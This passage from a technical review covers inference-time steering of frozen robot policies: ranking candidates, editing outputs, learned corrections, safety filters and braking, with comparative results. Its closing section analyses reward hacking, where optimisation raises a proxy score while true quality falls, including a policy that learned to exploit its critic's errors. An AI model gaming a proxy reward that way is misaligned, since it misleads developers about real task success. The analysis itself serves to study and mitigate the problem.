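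1. At each recorded moment, the frozen policy generates 32 candidates.
2. The system measures how much the policy's internal features differ between them, and calls the average variance u.
3. It compares u with the mean μ and standard deviation s for the same attempt, and gives the moment the weight w = exp( 0.5 · (u − μ) / s ), limited to between 0.4 and 2.5.
4. A small classifier learns to separate successful from failed attempts, with each moment counting according to its weight.

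A moment one standard deviation above the average thus counts 1.65 times, and one that far below counts 0.61 times.

Park and colleagues tested whether disagreement among candidates, u, identifies decisive moments. In each of 500 simulated situations, they tried different candidates and let the policy finish the task. The benefit of choosing the best candidate correlated moderately with u (rank correlation 0.49). If the policy makes the same mistake in every candidate, u is low even though the moment matters, but ranking could not help in that case anyway.

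In RoboCasa with 16 candidates, the method raised success from 32.2% to 38.1% with π0 and from 43.1% to 54.7% with π0.5. The same classifier without the weights reached 34.9% and 50.6%. On four real tasks with 24 trials each, success averaged 58% without ranking, 66% with the unweighted classifier and 72% with the weighted one. The difference between the two classifiers on the real tasks is only six successes in 96 trials, so the simulated results are better evidence for the weighting.

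The classifier takes the policy's internal features for each candidate as input, which worked better with π0.5 than using images and raw actions. The method therefore needs access to the policy network, unlike a verifier that scores only finished outputs.

### Identical candidates and missing modes

A policy that imitates its demonstrations more precisely may produce less varied candidates, which leaves less to rank. Attarian and colleagues found that some diffusion policies trained on a single task became almost deterministic, so choosing the best of ten samples was little better than taking one. For the policies in the first four rows of the table above, they stopped training early to keep some variation, which slightly lowered the success rate. Part of the gain from ranking in those rows may only recover that loss. Their π0.5 policy, trained on many tasks, varied enough without early stopping.

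Increasing N also helps less when the candidates are similar. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the success rate across the 24 simulated tasks was 43.8% with one candidate, 48.1% with four and 48.4% with 64. In Park and colleagues' tests of π0 on long LIBERO tasks, the success rate rose more steadily, from 84.0% with four candidates to 89.3% with 32. The best N therefore depends on both the policy and the verifier, and developers have to find it by testing.

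If a policy cannot produce the wanted mode, generating more candidates will not help. On a RoboCasa task in which the robot has to drive to a place in the kitchen, π0 had a 0% success rate without ranking and with all five ranking methods that Park and colleagues tested. π0.5 also failed every time without ranking, but three of the five methods raised its success rate to 15%, which shows that a policy can fail every time on its own and still produce useful candidates. A very rare mode is nearly as difficult to obtain as a missing one. In the toy test, the best of 1,024 noise vectors reached the target in only 3% of cases.

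### Choosing one chunk at a time

The user cares about the whole task, but ranking only compares chunks. If the score is the distance to a clicked point, the chunk with the best score may take the arm straight towards an obstacle that blocks the rest of the way. In the two-bowl example, there is a 43% chance that none of the first eight candidates reaches to the right. The arm then starts moving left, and a reach to the right may be even rarer among the next eight.

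Two experiments suggest that the difference between a chunk and a task matters in practice, though neither isolates it. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the third policy generates several actions at once, but the verifier scored only the first. Results with this policy were less consistent, and adding candidates sometimes lowered performance. In Attarian and colleagues' real-robot tests, the classifier and the time-to-success estimate performed about equally well on four tasks. On the longest task, the pen cap, the time-to-success estimate did much better, perhaps because it distinguishes a chunk that advances the task from one that merely belongs to a successful attempt.

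A verifier trained on outcomes looks beyond the current chunk, but its training attempts come from the unsteered policy, so it predicts what will happen if ranking stops after this choice. A chunk that leads to a difficult grasp may get a low score because the unsteered policy usually fails there, even though ranking would make the grasp succeed. Collecting new attempts with ranking switched on would give the verifier more accurate training data, but Attarian and colleagues leave this repeated training to future work.

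## Perturbation: editing an output the policy has produced

Ranking can only choose among movements that the policy proposes. A user who wants a different movement can instead change the output directly. The simplest edit, which Wang, Wang and colleagues call output perturbation, has three steps:

1. The policy generates a trajectory s₁ to s_T.
2. The user replaces the first k positions with their own, z₁ to z_k, usually by taking hold of the arm and moving it. The first k points of a sketched path can serve the same purpose.
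3. The policy generates a new continuation from z_k.

The robot's complete movement is then

x = [ z₁, …, z_k, sₖ₊₁, …, s_T ]

### Perfect up to step k

If the policy acts only on the current observation, its distribution over trajectories splits into two factors:

p(x) = p(s₁, …, s_k) · p(sₖ₊₁, …, s_T | s_k)

The edit replaces the first factor with the user's movement and keeps the second. The first k steps match the user's wishes exactly, so the distance ξ for a physical correction is zero. The second factor is reliable only if the demonstrations include states like z_k. In other states the network still outputs a movement, but it was not trained in a way that tested whether such a movement works.

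Suppose every demonstration has the gripper arrive above a bowl at a height of 20 centimetres from the table, then descend 15 centimetres to grasp the rim at a height of 5. The policy is heading for the left bowl, so the user pushes the arm to the right one and releases it at a height of 12 centimetres, a state that no demonstration contains. If the policy has learned to descend by 15 centimetres, it will drive the gripper towards a point 3 centimetres below the table top, but if it has learned to descend to a height of 5 centimetres, the grasp will succeed. Both rules fit the demonstrations equally well, and ξ is zero in both cases.

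Demonstrations that start from many heights would exclude the first rule, which is why robust policies tolerate editing better. In the toy kitchen, moving the arm by hand made the robot attempt the wanted skill more often than any other method did, but most of those attempts failed, as the next section describes.

### Moving the gripper straight to the target

A program can make the edit instead of a person. For example, Gökmen and colleagues compared their guidance method, contrastive direction steering, with a straight-line controller. The controller moves the gripper most of the way to the target before π0.5 takes over, both when the robot approaches an object and when it carries one. The table gives success rates in percent and adds results on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, to the LIBERO results given earlier.

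| Tasks | Policy alone | Straight reach | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard LIBERO tasks | 5.3 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| LIBERO-PRO | 58.9 | 36.6 | 63.8 |
| RoboLab-120, all tasks | 26.4 | 17.9 | 33.1 |
| RoboLab-120, simple | 28.4 | 16.9 | 35.7 |
| RoboLab-120, moderate | 27.4 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| RoboLab-120, complex | 16.7 | 6.9 | 24.5 |

On the hard LIBERO tasks, the policy usually goes to the wrong place, so even a crude movement to the right place triples its success rate. On LIBERO-PRO, the controller must have harmed tasks that the policy already did well. If the controller had failed every trial with a moved object or a changed goal, but kept the policy's results when only the appearance or wording changed, the average would still have been 45.7%.

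Gökmen and colleagues attribute the losses on both benchmarks to the straight line, which bypasses the approach the policy learned. The comparison with guidance on RoboLab-120 is slightly uneven, because guidance acted only while the robot approached an object, whereas the controller also moved the arm while the robot carried the object.

### Inserting action tokens

A policy that generates tokens allows a gentler edit, in which the user sets the broad direction of a chunk and the policy fills in the details. Chan and Kao call this action token intervention and apply it to π0-FAST:

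1. The user presses one of six direction keys, which the system turns into a gripper velocity, for example half a metre per second to the left.
2. The system converts this into joint velocities, repeats them for all ten steps of the chunk and encodes the result as tokens z̃.
3. It puts w of these tokens into the policy's sequence, starting at position b.
4. The policy generates the remaining tokens as usual.

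In symbols,

zᵢ = z̃ᵢ if b ≤ i < b + w, and otherwise zᵢ ~ p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, o)

The first few of π0-FAST's tokens set the general course of all ten steps, whereas overwriting the first k positions fixes every detail of the movement, but only for part of its duration.

To find a suitable w, Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl and told the robot to put "the block" in it, without saying which one. They inserted tokens for one second in the direction of one block. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the block divided by the distance the gripper travelled.

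| Tokens inserted | Robot took the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

Inserting one token did little better than the 25% expected by chance. With more than two, the robot tended to overshoot the block because the policy had fewer tokens left to refine the movement. When Chan and Kao inserted two tokens further along the sequence, the robot still put a block in the bowl, but it was less often the intended one.

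Inserting tokens has the same weakness as moving the arm by hand, since the policy might never have started that way itself. Chan and Kao checked whether the inserted tokens left the policy with only one way to continue. In 20 scenes of scattered blocks, the first token after the inserted ones was nearly predetermined, but the variety of possible tokens then recovered. This shows that the policy can still vary its movements, but not that those movements are good. The robot went on to complete its tasks, which is better evidence that they are.

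Seven users then tried the method on two household tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close the drawer. Its success rate rose from 10.0% without steering to 72.5% with it, and the median completion time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the second, the robot had to swap two sponges, using a spare plate as temporary storage. π0-FAST has no memory of earlier steps and never completed the swap without steering. Steering raised average progress from 16.7% to 93.8%, with each of the three required moves counted as a third of the task.

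These gains come partly from having a person watch the robot and remember where the sponges started. Chan and Kao expect that the same key presses without the policy would slam the drawer, whereas the steered robot closed it gently. However, the study compares steering with the policy alone, not with manual control.

### Learned corrections

A residual policy makes small edits automatically. It is a second network that receives the observation and the frozen policy's chunk a, and outputs a correction to add. In the version that *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) describes, the executed chunk is

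a* = a + λ · tanh(u)

where u is the network's raw output. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no number in the chunk can change by more than λ. (This λ limits the size of the correction and is unrelated to the weight in the tilted distribution.) Developers tune it by trial and error, because a larger λ can fix more mistakes but preserves less of the original behaviour.

*Dejavu* (2025) argues that corrections are easier to learn than complete actions, because the network only has to cover situations where the base policy is systematically wrong. A variant that ignored the base action and predicted a new one did consistently worse. According to the paper, corrections shrink towards zero when the network is uncertain, so the robot falls back on the base policy, though training only encourages this and does not guarantee it.

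Limiting the size of a correction doesn't make it harmless. In *CereVLA*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained corrections to bring a policy's actions closer to an expert's. On ten long LIBERO tasks with SmolVLA, a small VLA, the corrections turned 13.25% of all episodes from failure into success and 13.00% from success into failure, so the success rate rose only from 46.25% to 46.50%. An action closer to the expert's can still lead to failure if the robot is no longer where the expert was.

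Zeng and colleagues therefore added a veto. At each control step, a learned model predicts how the distances between gripper, object and goal will change with and without the correction. A classifier trained on simulated five-step replays estimates whether the correction will do harm over five steps. If both predict harm, and the outcomes predicted with and without the correction differ enough, the robot performs the policy's original action. Averaged over two sets of LIBERO tasks, SmolVLA's success rate was 57.1% alone, 59.3% with corrections and 64.0% with corrections and the veto. For π0.5, which already succeeded in 94.0% of trials alone, the rates were 95.0% with corrections and 95.4% with both. The veto cannot help if the original action is also wrong.

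A correction must also match how the policy was trained. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Policies to Moving Objects with Kinematic Residuals* (2026) adds the expected movement of an object to the policy's output, but only after training the policy on actions with that movement subtracted. An ordinary policy may already aim 2 centimetres ahead of an object on a conveyor belt, so adding another 2 centimetres would make it miss.

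### Safety filters

A safety filter changes an action only if it would break a limit. *FAITH* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a is the policy's action and â the one that the robot executes:

â = the action a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖², subject to B(s, a′) ≤ 0

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and B encodes the safety rule. The filter projects the action onto the nearest point of the safe set. If B is valid and the robot starts in a safe state, it stays safe as long as every executed action satisfies the rule, whatever the policy proposes.

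A common way to construct B is a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. The rule limits how fast the margin can shrink:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

Suppose the gripper is 10 centimetres from a wall and γ is 0.2. The policy proposes to move 5 centimetres towards the wall and 3 centimetres along it. The filter reduces the movement towards the wall to 2 centimetres and leaves the movement along it unchanged. In the next step the gripper may approach by at most 1.6 centimetres, a fifth of the remaining 8, so it never reaches the wall.

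The filter guarantees safety but not completion of the task. If the object is directly behind an obstacle, the filter can cancel the whole movement at every step, and the robot stands still indefinitely. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such unwanted resting points among the possible side effects, along with endless cycles and unbounded trajectories. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter kept a diffusion policy from spilling the contents of a bag but also from lifting the bag.

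The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the scene. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for π0.5 that treats every object except the current target as an obstacle. It identifies the target from one of the policy's attention heads, a part of the network that shows which areas of the image most influence the action. The table compares this filter, which updates all positions at every step, with one that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The figures are percentages averaged over four sets of simulated tasks.

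| Obstacle | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: fixed position | Collisions: updated | Safe success: no filter | Safe success: fixed position | Safe success: updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 88 | 18 | 24 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| Still, in the robot's path | 77 | 24 | 31 | 20 | 56 | 54 |
| Moving | 76 | 71 | 27 | 21 | 26 | 56 |

Safe success means completing the task without a collision. Both filters help greatly with still obstacles, but only the updated one helps much with moving ones. Even so, the robot collided in at least about a quarter of episodes. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can still hit something, and the camera-based estimates of an object's shape or position are sometimes wrong. Park, Zhang and colleagues also simplified the barrier function and describe the result as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

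### Braking instead of swerving

Filters that push the robot away from an obstacle can, like a user's nudge, put it in states that the demonstrations don't contain. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by changing only the robot's speed. Their system turns each chunk into a smooth path and plans how the robot could stop along it. It then calculates every place that a nearby person or object could reach before the robot stops. The robot continues only if it could still stop safely, and otherwise brakes without leaving the path. The policy's observations on the real robot include joint positions but no speeds, so slowing down doesn't put the policy in an unfamiliar situation.

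On three simulated tasks with an object moving across the table, a barrier-function filter reduced average success to 4%. With braking, success was 69% or 72%, depending on whether the safety rule allowed gentle contact. The same smooth paths without any safety check reached 70%, so braking itself barely affected success. The original controller reached 91%, and Römer and colleagues think most of the difference comes from small errors in converting gripper movements into joint movements.

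On a real robot that sorted blocks while a person reached into the workspace, the success rate was 43% with the barrier function and 80% with braking. Across all the real tasks, the unprotected policies broke the safety rules in every run, and 56% of the time overall, while the protected ones never did. The guarantee assumes known limits on how fast people and objects can move, on measurement errors and on how far the robot strays from its planned path. Braking can't get the robot past a stationary obstacle.

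### When to edit

Editing suits small corrections that keep the robot close to states in the policy's training data, such as a brief key press to adjust an approach that is slightly off target. Larger corrections require a robust policy. A developer can test robustness by pushing the arm off course during ordinary runs and counting how often the policy still completes the task.

A robot with hard safety limits needs a filter or braking even if the developer also uses guidance or ranking, because guidance only discourages violations and the candidates being ranked may all be unsafe. If a filter has to change most of the policy's actions, however, the robot will spend much of its time off its intended course, and the developer should change what the policy proposes.

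## Side-by-side tests of following the user and completing the task

Most results in the previous sections come from different robots, tasks and policies, which makes the methods hard to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran six sampling methods on the same frozen policies and measured alignment separately from validity. The six were plain random sampling, output perturbation, ranking, biased initialisation, ordinary guidance, and stochastic sampling, which repeats the guided update at each noise level. They tested all six in a maze, compared ranking with guidance in block stacking, and compared guidance, stochastic sampling and physical correction with the unsteered policy in a real toy kitchen.

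### Following a sketch through a maze

A diffusion policy and an action chunking transformer (ACT) learned from 4 million steps of collision-free movement through a maze. In this maze, ACT produced nearly the same path every time. The researchers paired 100 random locations with sketched paths, some of which ran through walls. Each method generated 32 trajectories per sketch, or 3,200 in total.

| Policy and method | Distance to sketch, closest trajectory | Distance to sketch, average | Collisions |
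|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, unsteered | 0.26 | 0.26 | 16% |
| ACT, ranking | 0.26 | 0.26 | 16% |
| ACT, output perturbation | 0.26 | 0.26 | 35% |
| Diffusion, unsteered | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Diffusion, ranking | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Diffusion, output perturbation | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Diffusion, biased initialisation | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Diffusion, guidance | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Diffusion, stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

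Ranking made no difference for ACT, because all 32 trajectories were the same. With the diffusion policy, it reduced the distance from 0.27 to 0.16. The unsteered 0.27 is presumably the distance of a trajectory picked at random, since the closest of 32 unsteered trajectories would match the ranking result. The collision rates for ranking equal the unsteered ones, which suggests that they were calculated over the whole batch. The trajectory that ranking selects may collide more often, because when a sketch passes through a wall, the trajectory closest to it is also the most likely to hit the wall.

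Output perturbation moved the starting point to a collision-free position early in the sketch and let the policy continue from there. The diffusion policy handled this well, but ACT's collision rate more than doubled.

Biased initialisation needs no gradient, yet its closest trajectory followed the user's sketch as well as ordinary guidance's did, and its trajectories were closer to the sketch on average. Both methods raised the collision rate from 1% to 6%. Stochastic sampling followed the sketches most closely and kept the rate at 1%, so in this maze following the user did not require more collisions. But it also used stronger guidance (60, against 20 for ordinary guidance) and ran the network four times as often.

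### Stacking blocks in a chosen order

The stacking policy learned in simulation from a motion planner that picked up blocks at random, built towers and sometimes took them apart. A user watched what the policy proposed, then drew a path in virtual reality towards the block they wanted next. A trial counted as aligned if the generated trajectory closest to the user's path went to that block, and as successful if the robot picked up and placed a block properly.

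| Outcome | Ranking | Guidance at every step | Guidance in the first half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right block, success | 33% | 15% | 67% |
| Right block, failure | 0% | 71% | 16% |
| Wrong block, success | 67% | 0% | 17% |
| Wrong block, failure | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| **Aligned in total** | 33% | 86% | 83% |
| **Successful in total** | 100% | 15% | 84% |

Ranking never disrupted a movement, but often none of the candidates went to the right block. With guidance at every step, the policy usually selected the right block and then failed to pick it up or place it. Switching guidance off halfway through denoising lowered alignment by 3 percentage points and raised success by 69 points.

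The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper gives two values for the guidance strength. The value is 25 in the text, but the heading of the results table lists 100 for guidance at every step and no strength for the version that stops halfway. If the two versions used different strengths, some of the improvement may come from weaker guidance rather than from stopping early.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also don't report how many trials they ran. Every percentage for ranking and half-length guidance is within one point of a multiple of a sixth, and every percentage for full guidance is within one point of a multiple of a seventh. Six or seven trials per method would produce these figures, but more trials could too. With samples that small, the gap between 15% and 84% is still probably real, but the gap between 83% and 86% is meaningless.

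### Switching skills in a real kitchen

In the toy kitchen, the policy generated new plans seven times a second. The user saw which skill the robot was about to perform and asked for a different one, either by clicking a point in the camera image or by moving the arm. The table adds the three steering methods to the unsteered results given earlier.

| Outcome | Unsteered | Guidance | Stochastic sampling | Physical correction |
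|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted skill, valid | 34% | 32% | 55% | 30% |
| Wanted skill, invalid | 4% | 5% | 16% | 59% |
| Other skill, valid | 56% | 50% | 18% | 7% |
| Other skill, invalid | 6% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| **Aligned in total** | 38% | 37% | 71% | 89% |
| **Valid in total** | 90% | 82% | 73% | 37% |

Weak guidance, with a strength of 5 compared with 100 for stochastic sampling, lowered validity by 8 points and did not change alignment. Wang, Wang and colleagues say on their project page that the strength is hard to tune in this task because small values have no effect and large ones break the plan.

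Physical correction made the robot attempt the skill the user wanted in 89% of trials, more than any other method, but only a third of those attempts succeeded. With stochastic sampling, the robot attempted the skill less often, but 77% of its attempts succeeded.

### Why the joint figure matters most

A person who asks for the bowl to go in the sink wants the robot to choose the sink and also not to drop the bowl. Only the first row of the kitchen table counts the trials that met both conditions. The two totals at the bottom don't determine it. If A is the share of aligned trials and V the share of valid ones, the share that are both can lie anywhere in the range

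max(0, A + V − 1) ≤ share aligned and valid ≤ min(A, V)

For stochastic sampling, that range is 44% to 71%, and the true figure is 55%. Each total is also misleading by itself. The unsteered policy has the best validity because in 56% of trials it competently does something other than what the user wants, and physical correction has the best alignment because it starts many movements that it can't finish.

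The joint figure still treats every other outcome as equally bad, which may not suit the user. Suppose a valid run of the wanted skill is worth b, an invalid run costs c, and a valid run of some other skill is worth nothing. The average value of a trial is then

- unsteered: 0.34 b − 0.10 c
- stochastic sampling: 0.55 b − 0.27 c
- physical correction: 0.30 b − 0.63 c

Stochastic sampling is better than no steering as long as c is less than about 1.2 b. That condition probably holds for a plastic bowl, but with a glass one the user might prefer to let the robot finish the wrong task and then ask again. Physical correction is worse than no steering for any value of c, at least with this policy.

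### How much of the loss is avoidable

Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which stronger steering improves alignment but causes more failures. Their results suggest that much of this trade-off comes from the method rather than the request. In the maze, stochastic sampling removed the extra collisions, and in the stacking task, stopping earlier removed most of the failures.

In the kitchen, some of the loss remained even with the best method. The skills users asked for weren't harder for the policy in general, since the unsteered robot completed 89% of its attempts at them and 90% of its attempts at other skills. Timing is a more likely cause than difficulty. The unsteered robot attempts a skill when its arm is already well placed for it, whereas a user may request the same skill when the arm is on its way to something else. If so, earlier requests would lead to fewer failures,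 but the experiment did not test this.

### First-time users

The person steering in these experiments could have known the system well, and Wang, Wang and colleagues left a user study to future work. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a small user study in *RoboPrompt*. A user draws a path, marks a point or gives a rough direction, and a separate small VLA turns this into a draft movement. The frozen policy then refines the draft by partly noising and denoising it, much as in biased initialisation. The first chunk follows the draft closely, and each later chunk gives the policy more control.

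After a five-minute introduction, six volunteers who had never used the system each steered a robot through five trials of putting bread in a toaster. They made about as much progress as experienced users and clearly more than the unsteered policy. Experienced users intervened less often because they could anticipate failures. These thirty trials on one task show that beginners can use such an interface, but not how well they would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

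In a larger experiment, Zou and colleagues measured alignment and progress separately. The robot had to put bread into a pot or one of two toaster slots, and its training data used the same instruction for all three targets. The table gives the range across them.

| Policy | Progress, unsteered | Progress, steered | Prompts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 72–90% | 99% |
| Diffusion policy | 47% | 58–71% | 97% |
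| FastWAM, a world-action model | 46% | 52–62% | 100% |

FastWAM followed every prompt but completed only slightly more than half of the task on average. This gap exists partly because "following" means much less here than in the kitchen. A prompt counted as followed if the robot then moved in the indicated direction, which the system almost guarantees by starting from a draft that points that way. Users also had to intervene between two and five times per run on average. A high score for following individual prompts is therefore weak evidence that a person will get the bread into the right slot.

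### Several methods on one VLA

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested diffusion policies that had each learned a single small domain. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on a large general-purpose policy, a frozen π0.5. Each method was run 150 times per task on 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks where the unsteered policy succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time. The success rate on these tasks measures both following the user and completing the task, because the robot has to choose the right object and place it properly.

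The proposed method edits the network's internal features. It records these features during up to ten successful and ten failed attempts at a task and trains linear classifiers to tell successes from failures. During the last denoising step, it shifts the features along the direction each classifier learned. A simpler version, contrastive activation addition, comes from work on language models and uses the difference between the average features of successful and failed attempts.

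Lei and colleagues sorted the tasks by main cause of failure. In seven, the robot mostly made a wrong choice, such as picking up butter instead of soup. In the other eight, it mostly moved imprecisely, for example by letting an object slip. They report the average gain in each group for their own method, and the table adds the same averages for the other methods, calculated from each method's task-by-task results.

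| Method | Average success | Gain where choices were wrong | Gain where movements were imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.4% | | |
| Gradient guidance | 43.6% | −1.4 points | −0.2 points |
| Ranking, 16 candidates | 58.6% | +7.0 points | +20.5 points |
| Contrastive activation addition | 62.6% | +13.3 points | +22.5 points |
| RoboIRS | 66.2% | +24.9 points | +19.1 points |

Ranking corrected imprecise movements as well as RoboIRS did, but it corrected wrong choices much less well. Ranking lowered the success rate on two of the tasks where the robot tended to take the wrong object. This fits the stacking experiment, where ranking failed whenever no candidate went to the right block. Ranking had the highest success rate on six tasks, RoboIRS on five and contrastive activation addition on four.

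Guidance had no useful effect because its classifier predicted success mainly from the scene, so its gradient with respect to the action was weak. Attarian and colleagues had the same problem with a verifier trained on noised actions, so the poor result may be due to the classifier rather than guidance itself.

The gains also depend on how much tuning each task receives. Lei and colleagues tried five strengths for each task, with 20 attempts at each, and reversed the direction of the shift if success fell steadily as the strength rose. A user with a new task would have to repeat this tuning. A shift learned for one version of a task raised success on a second version from 62% to 86% in one case, but lowered it in another where the robot confused different objects.

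Gökmen and colleagues tested a related method, COAST, which also adjusts internal features using successful and failed attempts. It barely changed π0.5's success rate, which went from 5.3% to 6.5% on the 62 hard LIBERO tasks and from 58.9% to 59.0% on LIBERO-PRO, and stayed at 26.4% on RoboLab-120. The hard tasks offer few successes to learn from, and Lei and colleagues had excluded such tasks.

In the same study, a method called Flow Control, which encodes the target's direction in the starting noise, raised LIBERO-PRO success slightly, to 60.5%, but lowered RoboLab-120 success to 20.0%. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the benchmark. In all of these robot comparisons, the best-performing method was the testers' own, and they knew best how to tune it.

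### Guidance and ranking on image models

Liang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They had already trained both on the score used in the comparison, a model's prediction of which pictures people prefer. They compared ranking, particle resampling, guidance from the critic they had trained alongside each model, and a combination that generates several guided pictures and keeps the best.

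Guidance alone scored higher than ranking on the older model but lower on the newer one, where both beat particle resampling. Combining guidance and ranking scored highest on both models, which suggests that they correct different shortcomings.

Liang and colleagues describe this as a comparison with the same sampling budget per prompt, but the four methods used different amounts of computation. Guidance generated one picture, while ranking and resampling each generated n. But each guided step also runs a forward and backward pass through a critic about as large as the image model, so a guided picture probably takes about as much computation as three ordinary ones. The combination generates n guided pictures and uses the most computation of the four, which may account for part of its lead.

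Particle resampling may have done badly because this version applies the full score at every step. The vague early estimates then count repeatedly, instead of cancelling out as they do with the Feynman–Kac weights described earlier.

All four results measure the score that the methods were trying to raise, so they don't show whether the pictures matched their prompts better. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) tested this with object detectors and human judges. It compared several gradient-free methods, including ranking and Feynman–Kac steering, with equal computation and the same score guiding each method. The method it proposes followed the prompts best by both measures.

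## Optimising a score that is only a proxy

Most scores are measurable proxies for goals that are hard to measure directly. Reward hacking occurs when steering raises the proxy while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Better sampling doesn't prevent this. An exact sampler would avoid the errors that guidance makes even with a perfect score, but it would still sample from a distribution tilted toward the wrong score.

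Every steering method favours outputs that score highly, whether they are good or the score overestimates their quality. For example, OGPO's policy learned to exploit its critic's errors, and ranking with V-GPS became less accurate beyond eight candidates.

### When more candidates stop helping

Suppose that the policy in the two-bowl example reaches properly for the right bowl in 10% of its chunks and knocks that bowl over in 0.1%. The rest go left. The user wants a proper reach to the right. The verifier gives a proper reach 1 point and a reach to the left 0, but it mistakenly gives the broken movement 2. Best-of-N then selects a proper reach if at least one candidate is proper and none is broken, which has probability

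0.999^N − 0.899^N

| Candidates | Average score | Proper reach to the right | Bowl knocked over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 57% | 0.8% |
| 44 | 1.03 | 95% | 4% |
| 100 | 1.10 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0% | 100% |

The average score keeps rising as candidates are added, but success peaks at 44 candidates. At first, adding candidates mainly raises the chance of finding a proper reach. Once the set almost certainly contains one, adding more mainly raises the chance of including a broken reach.

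The tilted distribution has the same weakness, so training with a KL penalty and perfectly accurate guidance would both have it too. In this example, the share of proper reaches peaks at 63% when λ = 3.4. At λ = 6 it falls to 20%, and the robot knocks the bowl over in 80% of runs. The tilted distribution does worse than best-of-N here because it depends on the size of the scoring mistake. The extra point multiplies the odds of a broken movement against a proper reach by e^λ, whereas best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

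For a robot, the danger also builds up over an episode. If each sampled chunk has the same 0.1% chance of being a broken movement that the score overrates, an unsteered episode of 50 chunks has a 5% chance of containing at least one. With 32 candidates per chunk, the chance rises to 80%. The best N for an episode can therefore be much smaller than the best N for a single choice.

### Coverage and the error of the reward model

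Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem for language models that choose among sampled replies. They compare the result with a better policy q*, which produces the replies one would like to have. Their bounds depend on two quantities:

C = average of q*(x) / p(x) over the outputs of q*

ε² = average of ( r(x) − r*(x) )² over the outputs of p

C measures how poorly the base policy p covers the wanted outputs, and ε is the reward model's typical error relative to the true reward r*. If q* always makes a proper reach to the right, each such reach is ten times as likely under q* as under p, so C is 10. The verifier is wrong by 2 points on 0.1% of chunks, so ε² is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

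Huang and colleagues prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee a shortfall in true reward much smaller than √C · ε, however many samples it draws. For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove the bound

shortfall ≤ R · C / N + √N · ε

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term covers the risk that no good candidate appears, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the risk of selecting an overrated candidate, and it grows with N. It grows because the reward model is accurate on average over typical outputs, while a large sample reaches rare outputs on which it may be badly wrong.

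With the best choice of N, the bound for best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3). If the reward model becomes eight times as accurate, this bound falls by a factor of four, while the theoretical limit falls by a factor of eight. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does no better than this bound. Best-of-N comes close to the theoretical limit if q* makes no output vastly more likely than p does. The bowl example meets that condition, since no chunk becomes more than ten times as likely.

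### Pessimistic rejection sampling

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose separates the number of samples from the strength of the steering. It aims at the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · max( 0, (r(x) − ℓ) / β )

An output's probability rises in a straight line with its score above a threshold ℓ, instead of exponentially as in the tilted distribution. This distribution is the exact optimum when the objective subtracts a χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. The method is pessimistic in the sense that it distrusts high scores on rare outputs. It has four steps:

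1. The policy generates N outputs, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system finds the ℓ for which max(0, (r − ℓ)/β) averages one over these outputs.
3. It goes through a batch of outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, (r − ℓ)/β). The first one accepted is the answer.
4. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample.

The developer sets β to control the strength of the tilt, and a larger N only makes the sampling more accurate. In the bowl example, β = 0.102 puts ℓ at zero, and the robot makes a proper reach in 98% of runs with enough samples. A smaller β is riskier, and at β = 0.01 the success rate falls to 89%. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to R/β, whereas rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can need a number that grows exponentially in R/β.

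Huang and colleagues tested the method on maths and science questions with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, using 8,192 replies per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single reply, for reward models of four sizes.

| Task and method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
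| School maths, pessimistic | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| Maths and chemistry, best-of-N | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| Maths and chemistry, pessimistic | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| Advanced maths, best-of-N | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |
| Advanced maths, pessimistic | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |

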